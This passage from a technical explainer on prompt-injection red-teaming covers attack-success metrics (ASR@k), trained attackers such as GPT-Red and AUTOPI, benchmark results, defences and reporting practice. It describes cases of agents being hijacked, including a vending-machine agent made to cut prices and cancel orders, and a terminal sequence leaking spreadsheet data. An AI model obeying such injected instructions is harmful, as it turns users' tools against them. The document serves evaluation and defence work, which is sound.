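where A is 1 if the model leaks p in the required form and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over users' requests and private data. The attacker does not know the real data, so it refines x on made-up examples. The researchers then measure how often x succeeds on examples that the attacker has not seen.

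AUTOPI instead writes a new injection for each scenario, given the user's task and the attacker's goal. Its success rate measures how often an attacker can succeed with text tailored to the scenario, which is closer to an attack on a chosen company. DeepMind's success rate measures how well one text works across many scenarios, which is closer to mass email. A system could resist one kind of attack well and the other badly.

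Shi and colleagues also found that more capable models were sometimes easier to attack, because they were better at following instructions, including the attacker's. Training on attacks made the models harder to attack without noticeably hurting their other abilities. Even so, Shi and colleagues do not call the models truly robust, because nobody can list every possible attack to train on.

### GPT-Red

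OpenAI trained an attacker, GPT-Red, at the same time as a varied group of defender models, and says it used as much computing power on GPT-Red as on some of its largest post-training runs. GPT-Red earned a reward for causing a valid failure. The defenders earned one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task, so they could not do well by refusing everything. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks.

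It is important to train an attacker against a variety of defenders. GPT-Red settled on a narrow class of strategies when it trained against a single defender. An attacker that has found one reliable weakness in its only opponent is unlikely to look for another.

Each training environment specified what GPT-Red could control, such as part of a file, a banner on a web page or the output of a tool. OpenAI then tested GPT-Red on scenarios it had not trained on, in an internal copy of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers.

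The announcement does not give the number of attempts or the cost for either side. A program can keep trying long after a person would have given up, so some of this large gap may come from persistence. Even so, a developer who relied on those human attacks would have badly underestimated how many scenarios were vulnerable.

OpenAI used injections from the trained GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. On OpenAI's hardest direct-injection benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one sixth as often as the company's best production model of four months earlier. It failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, averaged over all attempts in environments held out from training. OpenAI found no loss in the model's general abilities and no increase in refusals of legitimate requests.

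The 0.05% figure is impressive but hard to interpret, because GPT-5.6 learned from GPT-Red, the same attacker that later tested it. Although the test environments were new, GPT-5.6 had already trained against GPT-Red's style of attack. Forged reasoning also calls for caution, since OpenAI says only that its success rate is below 10%, which could still be many times higher than 0.05%. Testing with a separately trained attacker would better show how GPT-5.6 Sol handles attacks it has not prepared for.

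### Success over many attempts

Even a very low rate per attempt can become a high rate per scenario if the attacker keeps trying. The usual measure is ASR@k, the share of scenarios that the attacker breaks at least once within k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

ASR@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.5% and k = 100, this gives 1 − 0.995^100 = 1 − 0.606 = 0.394. An attack that fails 199 times out of 200 would therefore succeed at least once in about 39% of scenarios, given 100 attempts at each.

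But real attempts are not independent. The next table compares published results with the formula's predictions from the single-attempt success rate. The Opus 4.5 figures come from a Gray Swan benchmark reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat and are for the model operating a computer through its screen without added safeguards. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet figures come from the US AI Safety Institute, which repeated its attacks 25 times.

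| Model | One attempt, % | Attempts | Measured, % | Predicted if independent, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57 | 25 | 80 | almost 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 10 | 33.6 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 100 | 63.0 | 99.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8 | 200 | 78.6 | almost 100 |

The measured rates are all lower than the formula predicts, probably mainly because some scenarios are much harder to break than others. Suppose attempts succeed 5% of the time in one tenth of scenarios and never succeed in the rest. The average is again 0.5% per attempt, but after 100 attempts the attacker has broken only about 10% of scenarios. When k is more than one, scenarios of unequal difficulty always give a lower ASR@k than equally difficult scenarios with the same average success rate per attempt.

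Attempts within one scenario also tend to be similar. If an agent ignores a request because it is unrelated to the user's task, ten rewordings will probably fail too. An adaptive attacker has the opposite effect, because it can learn from failures and improve its later attempts. The formula's estimate can therefore be too high or too low, so testers have to measure ASR@k by making the attempts.

A tester whose attacker doesn't adapt can save some work. If the attacker makes n attempts at a scenario and c succeed, the estimated chance of at least one success in k attempts is

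1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is again the number of ways to choose b things from a. One success in 200 attempts gives 50% for k = 100, because a random half of the attempts has an even chance of including the successful one. This doesn't work for an adaptive attacker, whose 150th attempt depends on the previous 149. There the tester has to count from the first attempt.

The number of attempts can also change which system looks safer. Suppose attacks on system A succeed 2% of the time in every scenario, while attacks on system B succeed 20% of the time in 30% of scenarios and never in the others. With one attempt, A has an ASR of 2% and B has 6%. With 100 attempts, A has an ASR@k of about 87% and B has about 30%. A developer who saw only the single-attempt figures would choose A, even though B is safer against attackers who can keep trying.

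A large attempt budget does not help if the tester reports only the average success rate per attempt. In tests of its browser agent, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment and reported the share of attacks that succeeded. This was 8.0% for Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. If every environment received 100 attempts, 1.4% could mean that the attacker succeeded at least once in every environment, or in only about one in 70.

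### Comparing attackers at equal cost

Attempts are a poor unit for comparing attackers, because some attackers use much more computing power per attempt. Damianakis and Psounis calculate that, including training, one AUTOPI attempt takes 0.6 GPU-seconds (seconds of work by one of the processors that run the models). The three attackers they compared it with take between 2.9 and 14.5 per attempt. A comparison at 100 attempts each would therefore give the most compute-intensive attacker about 24 times as much computing power as AUTOPI.

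Damianakis and Psounis instead gave each attacker as much compute as a full AUTOPI run uses, and counted the trained attackers' training toward that limit. This is fairer, though how fair depends on how often an attacker will be used. Training happens only once, so an attacker that needs a lot of compute per scenario over 1,000 scenarios may need little over a million. A developer who tests every new model for years would care more about the compute needed for each additional attempt.

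In a second comparison, each attacker got as many attempts as time and computing power allowed. All the results for Claude Haiku 5.5 come from this comparison, including the claim that AUTOPI's attack success rate was 20% to 50% higher than its rivals'. AUTOPI broke 6 of 97 scenarios, so that lead amounts to one or two scenarios, and the attackers were not held to the same number of attempts.

An attempt budget also needs a definition of an attempt. In AUTOPI, each run of the agent counts as one attempt. An injection that fails a basic check before reaching the agent doesn't count, but a run that crashes does, even though it doesn't test the model. An unreliable test system could therefore make a model look more secure than it is.

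### Results for current models

Developers have only recently begun to publish results by number of attempts. VentureBeat compared four companies' safety documents in June 2026 and found that only Anthropic showed how success rates rose with more attempts. OpenAI gave a single score against known attacks, Meta gave one on AgentDojo, and Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. Google has since reported results after 150 attempts.

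The table shows some of the most recent figures, which describe very different tests.

| Model | Attack | Attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's injection benchmark | 15 | 2.0% succeeded |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | General adaptive attacker, tool use | 150 | Broke 40% of scenarios |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red, direct injection | Average over all attempts | 0.05% of attempts succeeded |

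Ranking the three models from this table would be a mistake. Damianakis and Psounis report that Anthropic and Google use the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena to replay a fixed set of attacks from the public competition, so the 15 attempts on Opus 5 seem to be old attacks that were not revised for that model. Google's attacker could revise its injections and had ten times as many attempts. GPT-Red could also adapt, but OpenAI averaged its results per attempt.

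Comparisons within one test are more useful. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* compares the 2.0% for Opus 5 with 5.5% for Opus 4.8, the previous model. Opus 5 also had no failures in 129 browser scenarios. By the method used earlier for 40 runs, that result is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3% in similar scenarios, but it is still a clear improvement on Opus 4.5's browser results.

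Opus 5.5 followed in September 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection evaluation in the document, but it was more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in text the user pastes. Mimura (2026) reported on the Japanese site Security Measures Lab that Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 were in the group with the lowest attack success rates on Gray Swan's indirect-injection test, among the models Anthropic compared.

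Results for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 show why one test is not enough to judge a model's resistance to prompt injection. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's strongest models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. On a Gray Swan benchmark it did worse than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, mostly when it operated a computer through its screen.

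The same pattern was much stronger in Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its screen, 200 attempts raised the success rate to 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Allowing more attempts makes little difference where an attacker has no way in, but it quickly exposes weaknesses that a single attempt might miss.

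### Do these attackers know too much?

Most real attackers have much less information than AUTOPI. They rarely know what the user will ask, they cannot read the agent's tool calls, and each failed attempt may alert someone. Damianakis and Psounis call their assumptions deliberately permissive and say that their results do not estimate the risk from real-world attackers.

A public challenge that Willison describes supports the objection. In 6,000 attempts, nobody got a secret out of an email agent running on Opus 4.6, whose prompt told it never to reveal credentials or run code in response to an email. If the attempts had been independent, this would put the success rate below about 0.05% per attempt, but many participants probably tried similar ideas. The same model failed often when it operated a computer, but the task and the attackers were different, so the comparison cannot show how much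 the attackers' knowledge mattered.

Real attackers can overcome some of these disadvantages by practising elsewhere. OpenAI tested GPT-Red on a vending machine in its office, which was built by Andon Labs and run by an AI agent. GPT-Red got a description of the system and practised on a simulated copy, where it could see the agent's tool calls. It then attacked the real machine and achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordering a new item worth over $100 and offering it for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order. Nobody responsible for the real machine would have noticed the failed attempts in the simulation. But the simulation closely matched the real system, and an outsider would usually have only a rougher copy.

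An attacker can also spread attempts over many victims. Sending an email containing an injection to 10,000 people is 10,000 attempts. At a success rate of 0.05%, about five of their assistants would follow its instructions. This is why Shi and colleagues concentrate on injections that work for many users.

In other ways, the test attackers are weaker than real ones. AUTOPI cannot choose where to place an injection, use images, or adjust individual tokens based on a model's internals. Many tests of models leave out the filters and monitoring that protect the finished product, which makes the product look less secure than it is. A high ASR@k against a well-informed attacker therefore shows that a weakness exists, but not how often criminals will find it. A low ASR@k against a well-informed attacker is more reassuring than a low one against an uninformed attacker, if the budget was large and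 the attacker tried different ideas.

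## What a mature red-teaming programme tests and reports

A developer with a strong attacker and a large attempt budget still has to decide what to attack, which outcomes count as harm and what to do with the results. Several companies and public bodies have published advice on parts of this work.

### Published guidance

CrowdStrike ended its July 2026 announcement of new techniques with four recommendations for security teams:

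- Map every place that the model's context can come from, including files, memory, tool outputs, emails and business software.
- Test beyond override phrases, with boundary mimicry, indirect injection, delayed activation and several ways of disguising or implying an instruction.
- Label a composite attack by its parts, because "prompt injection" alone is too vague to show which control needs improving.
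- Record prompts and responses while the system is in use, along with who is using it and which models and agents are involved.

CrowdStrike sells a product that monitors prompts and detects injections, so it has a commercial interest in the advice, especially the last item. The advice is still sound, since a team that hasn't kept the prompt will struggle to reproduce the attack. But CrowdStrike doesn't say how many attempts to make, how to score them, or how to measure a defence's downsides for the user.

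In August, OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list of the ten most serious risks for applications built on language models. Prompt injection came first for the third edition running, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* describes the number of recorded incidents as relatively low. Excessive agency, which means giving a system more permissions or autonomy than it needs, is third. According to ReversingLabs, the project's leaders advise developers to build the surrounding system so that nothing critical breaks when someone manipulates the model, instead of trying to build a model that nobody can manipulate. OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* puts threat modelling before any testing and has separate tests for direct and indirect injection.

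US government advice comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST formerly called the US AI Safety Institute. In NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, CAISI staff recommend adapting attacks to the target, repeating them, and reporting results for each attacker goal separately. These recommendations come from experiments and are not a formal standard. In January 2026, CAISI was still collecting public comments on agent security through NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*.

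*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes Google's cycle of finding, cataloguing, fixing and retesting, but gives no attack success rates. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 operations at Microsoft.

### Describing the system

Bullwinkel and colleagues start from a possible harm and work back to how an attacker could cause it. They find this more likely to produce useful results than starting from a list of attack techniques. For each weakness, they record the system, the person they are imitating, the techniques, the fault that let the attack work and the attack's impact.

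For an email assistant, this means listing what it can read, whom it can write to, what it can change and which actions need the user's approval. If it can read contracts and write to anyone, a leaked contract is an obvious harm to test for. If it can only draft replies, the tester should check what the drafts contain and whether users review them before sending.

A model's abilities also affect which tests are worthwhile. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a small model may be unable to read an advanced encoding, in which case testing it with encoded attacks would probably waste resources. This reason for skipping the tests no longer holds when the developer switches to a more capable model.

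### Two systems compared

Chang and colleagues contrast an email assistant that has long-term memory with a tool that summarises one document in a single turn. Red teams can use their nine dimensions to plan tests for both.

An email assistant might read mail from inside and outside the company, trust internal senders, and be able to send messages. A document summariser might accept one PDF, treat it as untrusted, have no tools or memory, and answer only once.

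| Dimension | Email assistant with memory | Single-document summariser |
|---|---|---|
| Source label | Trusted and untrusted senders | Untrusted only |
| Fragmentation | One email, or parts in several | One input only |
| Presentation visibility | Visible and hidden text | Visible and hidden text |
| Instruction interpretability | Plain text, and text that needs decoding or translating | The same |
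| Conditionality | With and without a condition, which a later session may meet | With and without a condition, which the single request must meet |
| Agent state modification | One-off effects and changes to memory | One-off effects only |
| Topic relation | On-topic and off-topic | On-topic and off-topic |
| Intended effect | Changes to actions or only to content | Changes to content only |
| Original-task completion | User's task preserved or disrupted | User's task preserved or disrupted |

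According to Chang and colleagues, testers can rule out three values from the system's design alone: a trusted source, hidden text and a change to the agent's state. The summariser has no trusted sources and no memory, which excludes the first and third, but hidden text stays in the plan because a PDF can contain text the reader doesn't see. The other two exclusions follow from the definitions, because a single document is a single input and an agent without tools has no actions to add or reorder.

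All nine properties can vary for the assistant, so all 512 configurations and 144 pairs of values are possible. Only five can vary for the summariser, which leaves 2^5 = 32 configurations. Its possible pairs fall to 86:

- 40 from the ten pairs of dimensions in which both can vary
- 40 from the twenty pairs in which only one can vary
- 6 from the six pairs in which neither can vary

Even a complete test of the summariser would cover only about 60% of all 144 pairs. The report should therefore give coverage as a share of the pairs that are possible in the system, and state the reason for each exclusion. If the developer later lets the summariser follow links, several exclusions will no longer hold.

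The table is only part of the plan. Both systems also need tests from each of the six PIAtlas classes, including some direct injections.

### Running the tests

Static tests are the natural place to start. Google keeps a catalogue of attacks drawn from public disclosures and from the work of its own red teams, automated attackers and paid outside researchers. According to Gavish, staff reproduce each new vulnerability, check for duplicates, label its technique and impact, and assign it to someone. Such a catalogue is mainly useful for regression tests because, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), static attacks on simple agents have been saturated since mid-2025.

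The test environment also needs checking, because if a bug makes an attack impossible, the system will appear to have resisted it. CAISI's staff spent several days improving AgentDojo, which included fixing bugs in its scenarios. They also added attacker goals that the benchmark lacked, such as running a downloaded program and stealing large amounts of data.

A mature programme also runs adaptive tests. In CAISI's tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the red teamers wrote their attacks on some user tasks and measured them on others. This matters because an attack tuned to one task might fail on another. The attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings, though nobody had designed them for those settings.

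The tester also has to choose which version of the product to attack. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) compares the options. Testing an early model without safeguards shows what the developer has to contain, but the findings may be out of date by release. Testing the released product covers all its protections, but real users are already exposed to whatever the testers find.

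### Scoring, fixing and retesting

An average success rate can hide the most dangerous result. CAISI's 57% average for single attempts covered five attacker goals, from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. Attacks that made the agent run a malicious script often succeeded, and could let the attacker do much more. Attempts to steal a large amount of data succeeded less often, but NIST warns against dismissing them because the damage would be so great.

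Each successful attack needs a record that someone else can use. OpenAI usually asks its outside testers for the prompts and responses, the type of problem, a risk level and the reasons for that level. For an agent, the record also needs to include the tool calls and the agent's memory before and after the attack.

At Microsoft, the red team finds weaknesses and product teams fix them. Google can quickly change a rule, for example to restrict which tools may run in sequence, while it does the slower work of retraining its detectors.

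Google then generates variants of the new attack, using some for training and keeping others for validation. It runs simulated attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs with the defence on and off to measure the defence's effect. But the training and validation variants come from the same known attacks, so a good result may not carry over to new kinds of attack. Testers should also rerun the adaptive attacker, because the fix has changed the system it targets.

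### Why the model and the whole system need separate tests

A model test checks whether the model obeys an injected instruction, while a system test checks whether the attacker achieves their goal when all the product's other protections are working.

A vulnerable model can be part of a fairly safe system. An assistant without permission to write to outsiders cannot email them a contract, even if an injection completely fools its model. CaMeL's separate planning likewise gives an injection little chance to add new actions.

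The software around a model can also leak data. Chang and colleagues describe a case in which a user asked a command-line assistant about one customer in a spreadsheet that contained an injection. The model's answer included a sequence that the macOS Terminal program turned into a network request carrying data from other rows. The attack worked without the model choosing a tool, so a tester who checked only tool calls would have missed it.

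*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations with more than 20,000 attacks from an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was a filter in the application's own code, which checked each response before the user received it and let through no secrets in 15,000 attacks. This result is narrow because software can search a reply for a known secret fairly easily, but a filter on replies would not stop an agent from paying the wrong account.

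A team that ran only the system test would have recorded no leaks and might not have known that the filter alone prevented them. If it had tested only the model, it would have reported a serious weakness without learning that the product's filter stopped the leaks.

*OWASP LLM01*, an earlier version of OWASP's entry on prompt injection, recommends treating the model as an untrusted user when testing access controls. A tester can do this by openly giving the agent the attacker's goal and checking whether the permissions stop it. The tester then doesn't need to find a working injection to learn how much damage one could do.

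A defence also needs testing with the model it will protect. Chang and colleagues repeated their experiment on 40 rewritten AgentDojo cases with two older models. The figures are percentages, and attack success rate (ASR) is measured over one attempt per case.

| Defence | GPT-4o mini, ASR | GPT-4o mini, utility under attack | Llama 3.3 70B, ASR | Llama 3.3 70B, utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
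| None | 45 | 70 | 25 | 35 |
| CaMeL | 5 | 32.5 | 2.5 | 25 |
| PromptArmor | 12.5 | 75 | 5 | 35 |

The Llama agent completed only 35% of user tasks with PromptArmor, but it did no better without a defence, so the low rate is not evidence that PromptArmor reduced task completion. With only 40 cases, the differences in attack success rate between the two defences could be due to chance.

### Replaying successful attacks against three defences

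Damianakis and Psounis directly compared an unprotected model with the same model inside a defended system. Their AUTOPI attacker had succeeded against Qwen3.6-35B in 351 scenarios from AgentDojo's banking, travel and team chat settings. They took one successful injection from each scenario and replayed it once, unchanged, with a defence around the model.

The injections succeeded again in 7.7% of the scenarios (about 27) with Progent, 2.6% (about 9) with DRIFT and 8.3% (about 29) with ROPE, a defence that enforces rules according to where text came from. The defences also reduced benign utility, the share of user tasks completed with no injection present, by 18 to 32 percentage points.

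The success rates are a lower bound on what AUTOPI could achieve, because it had written the injections for an unprotected agent, in some cases after hundreds of attempts, without feedback from the defences. For the same reason, the replay is a poor basis for ranking the three defences.

Even so, the defences probably provide real protection. In a separate study that Damianakis and Psounis cite, the success rate of AutoDojo's adaptive attack also stayed below 10% against each of them. Replaying the injections without a defence would give a better estimate of how much the defences help, since some injections might fail on a second run anyway.

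Testers can look for harm within the actions a design permits, even when the design, like CaMeL, resists injected text by construction. CaMeL did not stop every attack in Chang and colleagues' experiment, where the rewritten attacks changed the content of actions and answers. Damianakis and Psounis argue that rewriting injections cannot test such designs, but this is true only of attacks the design rules out.

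### What a report should state

Chang and colleagues want developers of defences to state separately which attacks they tested, which they claim to stop and which they consider out of scope. Damianakis and Psounis ask for coverage and results by class alongside the adaptive attack success rate (ASR). Together with the other guidance, these recommendations give a fairly complete list of what to test and report.

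| Item | What the report should give |
|---|---|
| Scenarios | User tasks, attacker goals, test dates, and the exact versions of the model and product |
| Channels | Each route tested, and who could place text there |
| Classes and combinations | Which technique classes and pairs of properties the tests used, and how often |
| Exclusions | What the team left out, and whether the reason was the product's design, a limit of the test environment or lack of time |
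| Attempt budget | Attempts per scenario, what counted as an attempt, and what the attacker saw after each one |
| Results per class | The ASR per scenario for every class, including the worst |
| Harm achieved | Results for each attacker goal, with its severity |
| Utility under attack | User tasks completed, with and without the defence |
| False alarms | The share of harmless material blocked, including material that resembles an attack |
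| Uncertainty | A range for each rate, and how often the judge and the labels are wrong |

Measuring the attack success rate for each class takes more tests than measuring the overall average. Suppose a team runs 60 independent scenarios for each of the six classes and no attack succeeds in any of the 360. By the method used earlier for 40 runs, the true rate could be up to about 1% overall, but up to about 6% in each class. Lowering that limit to 1% for every class would take about 360 scenarios per class, or 2,160 in total, again with no successful attacks.

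The reasons for exclusions matter as much as the list. Memory might be out of scope because the product has none, which is reassuring, or because the test environment cannot run a second session, which leaves a possible weakness untested. Readers cannot tell which is true if the report lists memory as out of scope without giving the reason.

### What testing costs

On AgentDojo with Qwen3.6-35B, AUTOPI's full coverage-seeking run took about 305,000 agent runs and 96 GPU-hours. A reduced version, which tried each sub-technique once and did not revise failures, took about 29 GPU-hours. It succeeded with 26 of the 34 techniques, compared with 31 for the full run, but broke only 24.4% of scenarios, compared with 42.9%. A team with a small budget could therefore use the reduced version to look for neglected techniques, as long as it did not treat the low attack success rate as evidence of security.

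Every test call to a commercial model also costs money. Damianakis and Psounis did not attack the strongest models, such as Opus 5.5 or GPT-6, because running four attackers at hundreds of attempts per scenario would have exceeded their budget. There may therefore be the least independent evidence about the models that are hardest to break.

Human red teaming is expensive. Ahmad and colleagues warn that smaller organisations may be unable to do it at scale, and suggest turning human findings into automated tests that are cheap to repeat. Microsoft built PyRIT, an open-source tool, because it had too many products to test entirely by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues still consider human judgement crucial.

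An organisation that buys a model can save money by relying on the developer's tests, if the developer reports them in enough detail. The organisation still has to test its own permissions, channels and memory, because the developer has never seen that combination.

### Publishing attacks or withholding them

Researchers disagree about how much attack material to release. Damianakis and Psounis published the whole PIAtlas corpus, AUTOPI's code and the injections AUTOPI generated. *PISmith* (2026), which trains an attacker with reinforcement learning, acknowledges that such tools can be misused but promises to release its code with documentation of its intended use. By contrast, Damianakis and Psounis knew of no public code for OpenAI's GPT-Red or Google's ASPIRE.

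Publication lets other researchers check a result, compare attackers and test their own defences. Damianakis and Psounis could compare AUTOPI only with attackers whose code they could run, so nobody outside OpenAI can say whether GPT-Red covers more techniques than AUTOPI. But criminals can also use a published attack, and a note about intended use will not stop them. Ahmad and colleagues are particularly concerned about techniques that are not yet widely known, and recommend strict access controls and responsible disclosure. Publication also makes static tests obsolete sooner.

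The open release of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena includes all 41 scenarios but only 95 attack texts. Other researchers can run their own attackers on the scenarios, while most of the working attacks remain unpublished. CAISI receives data from the competition, including participants' attack strategies, according to NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

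A similar division makes sense for most companies. They can publish the scenarios, technique labels, budgets and results, and give working injections to the affected developer first. Attacks that no longer work on current products are less risky to release, and releasing them would let outsiders check the labels. Withholding everything is harder to justify, because readers would have to accept the company's success rate without knowing what it had tried.
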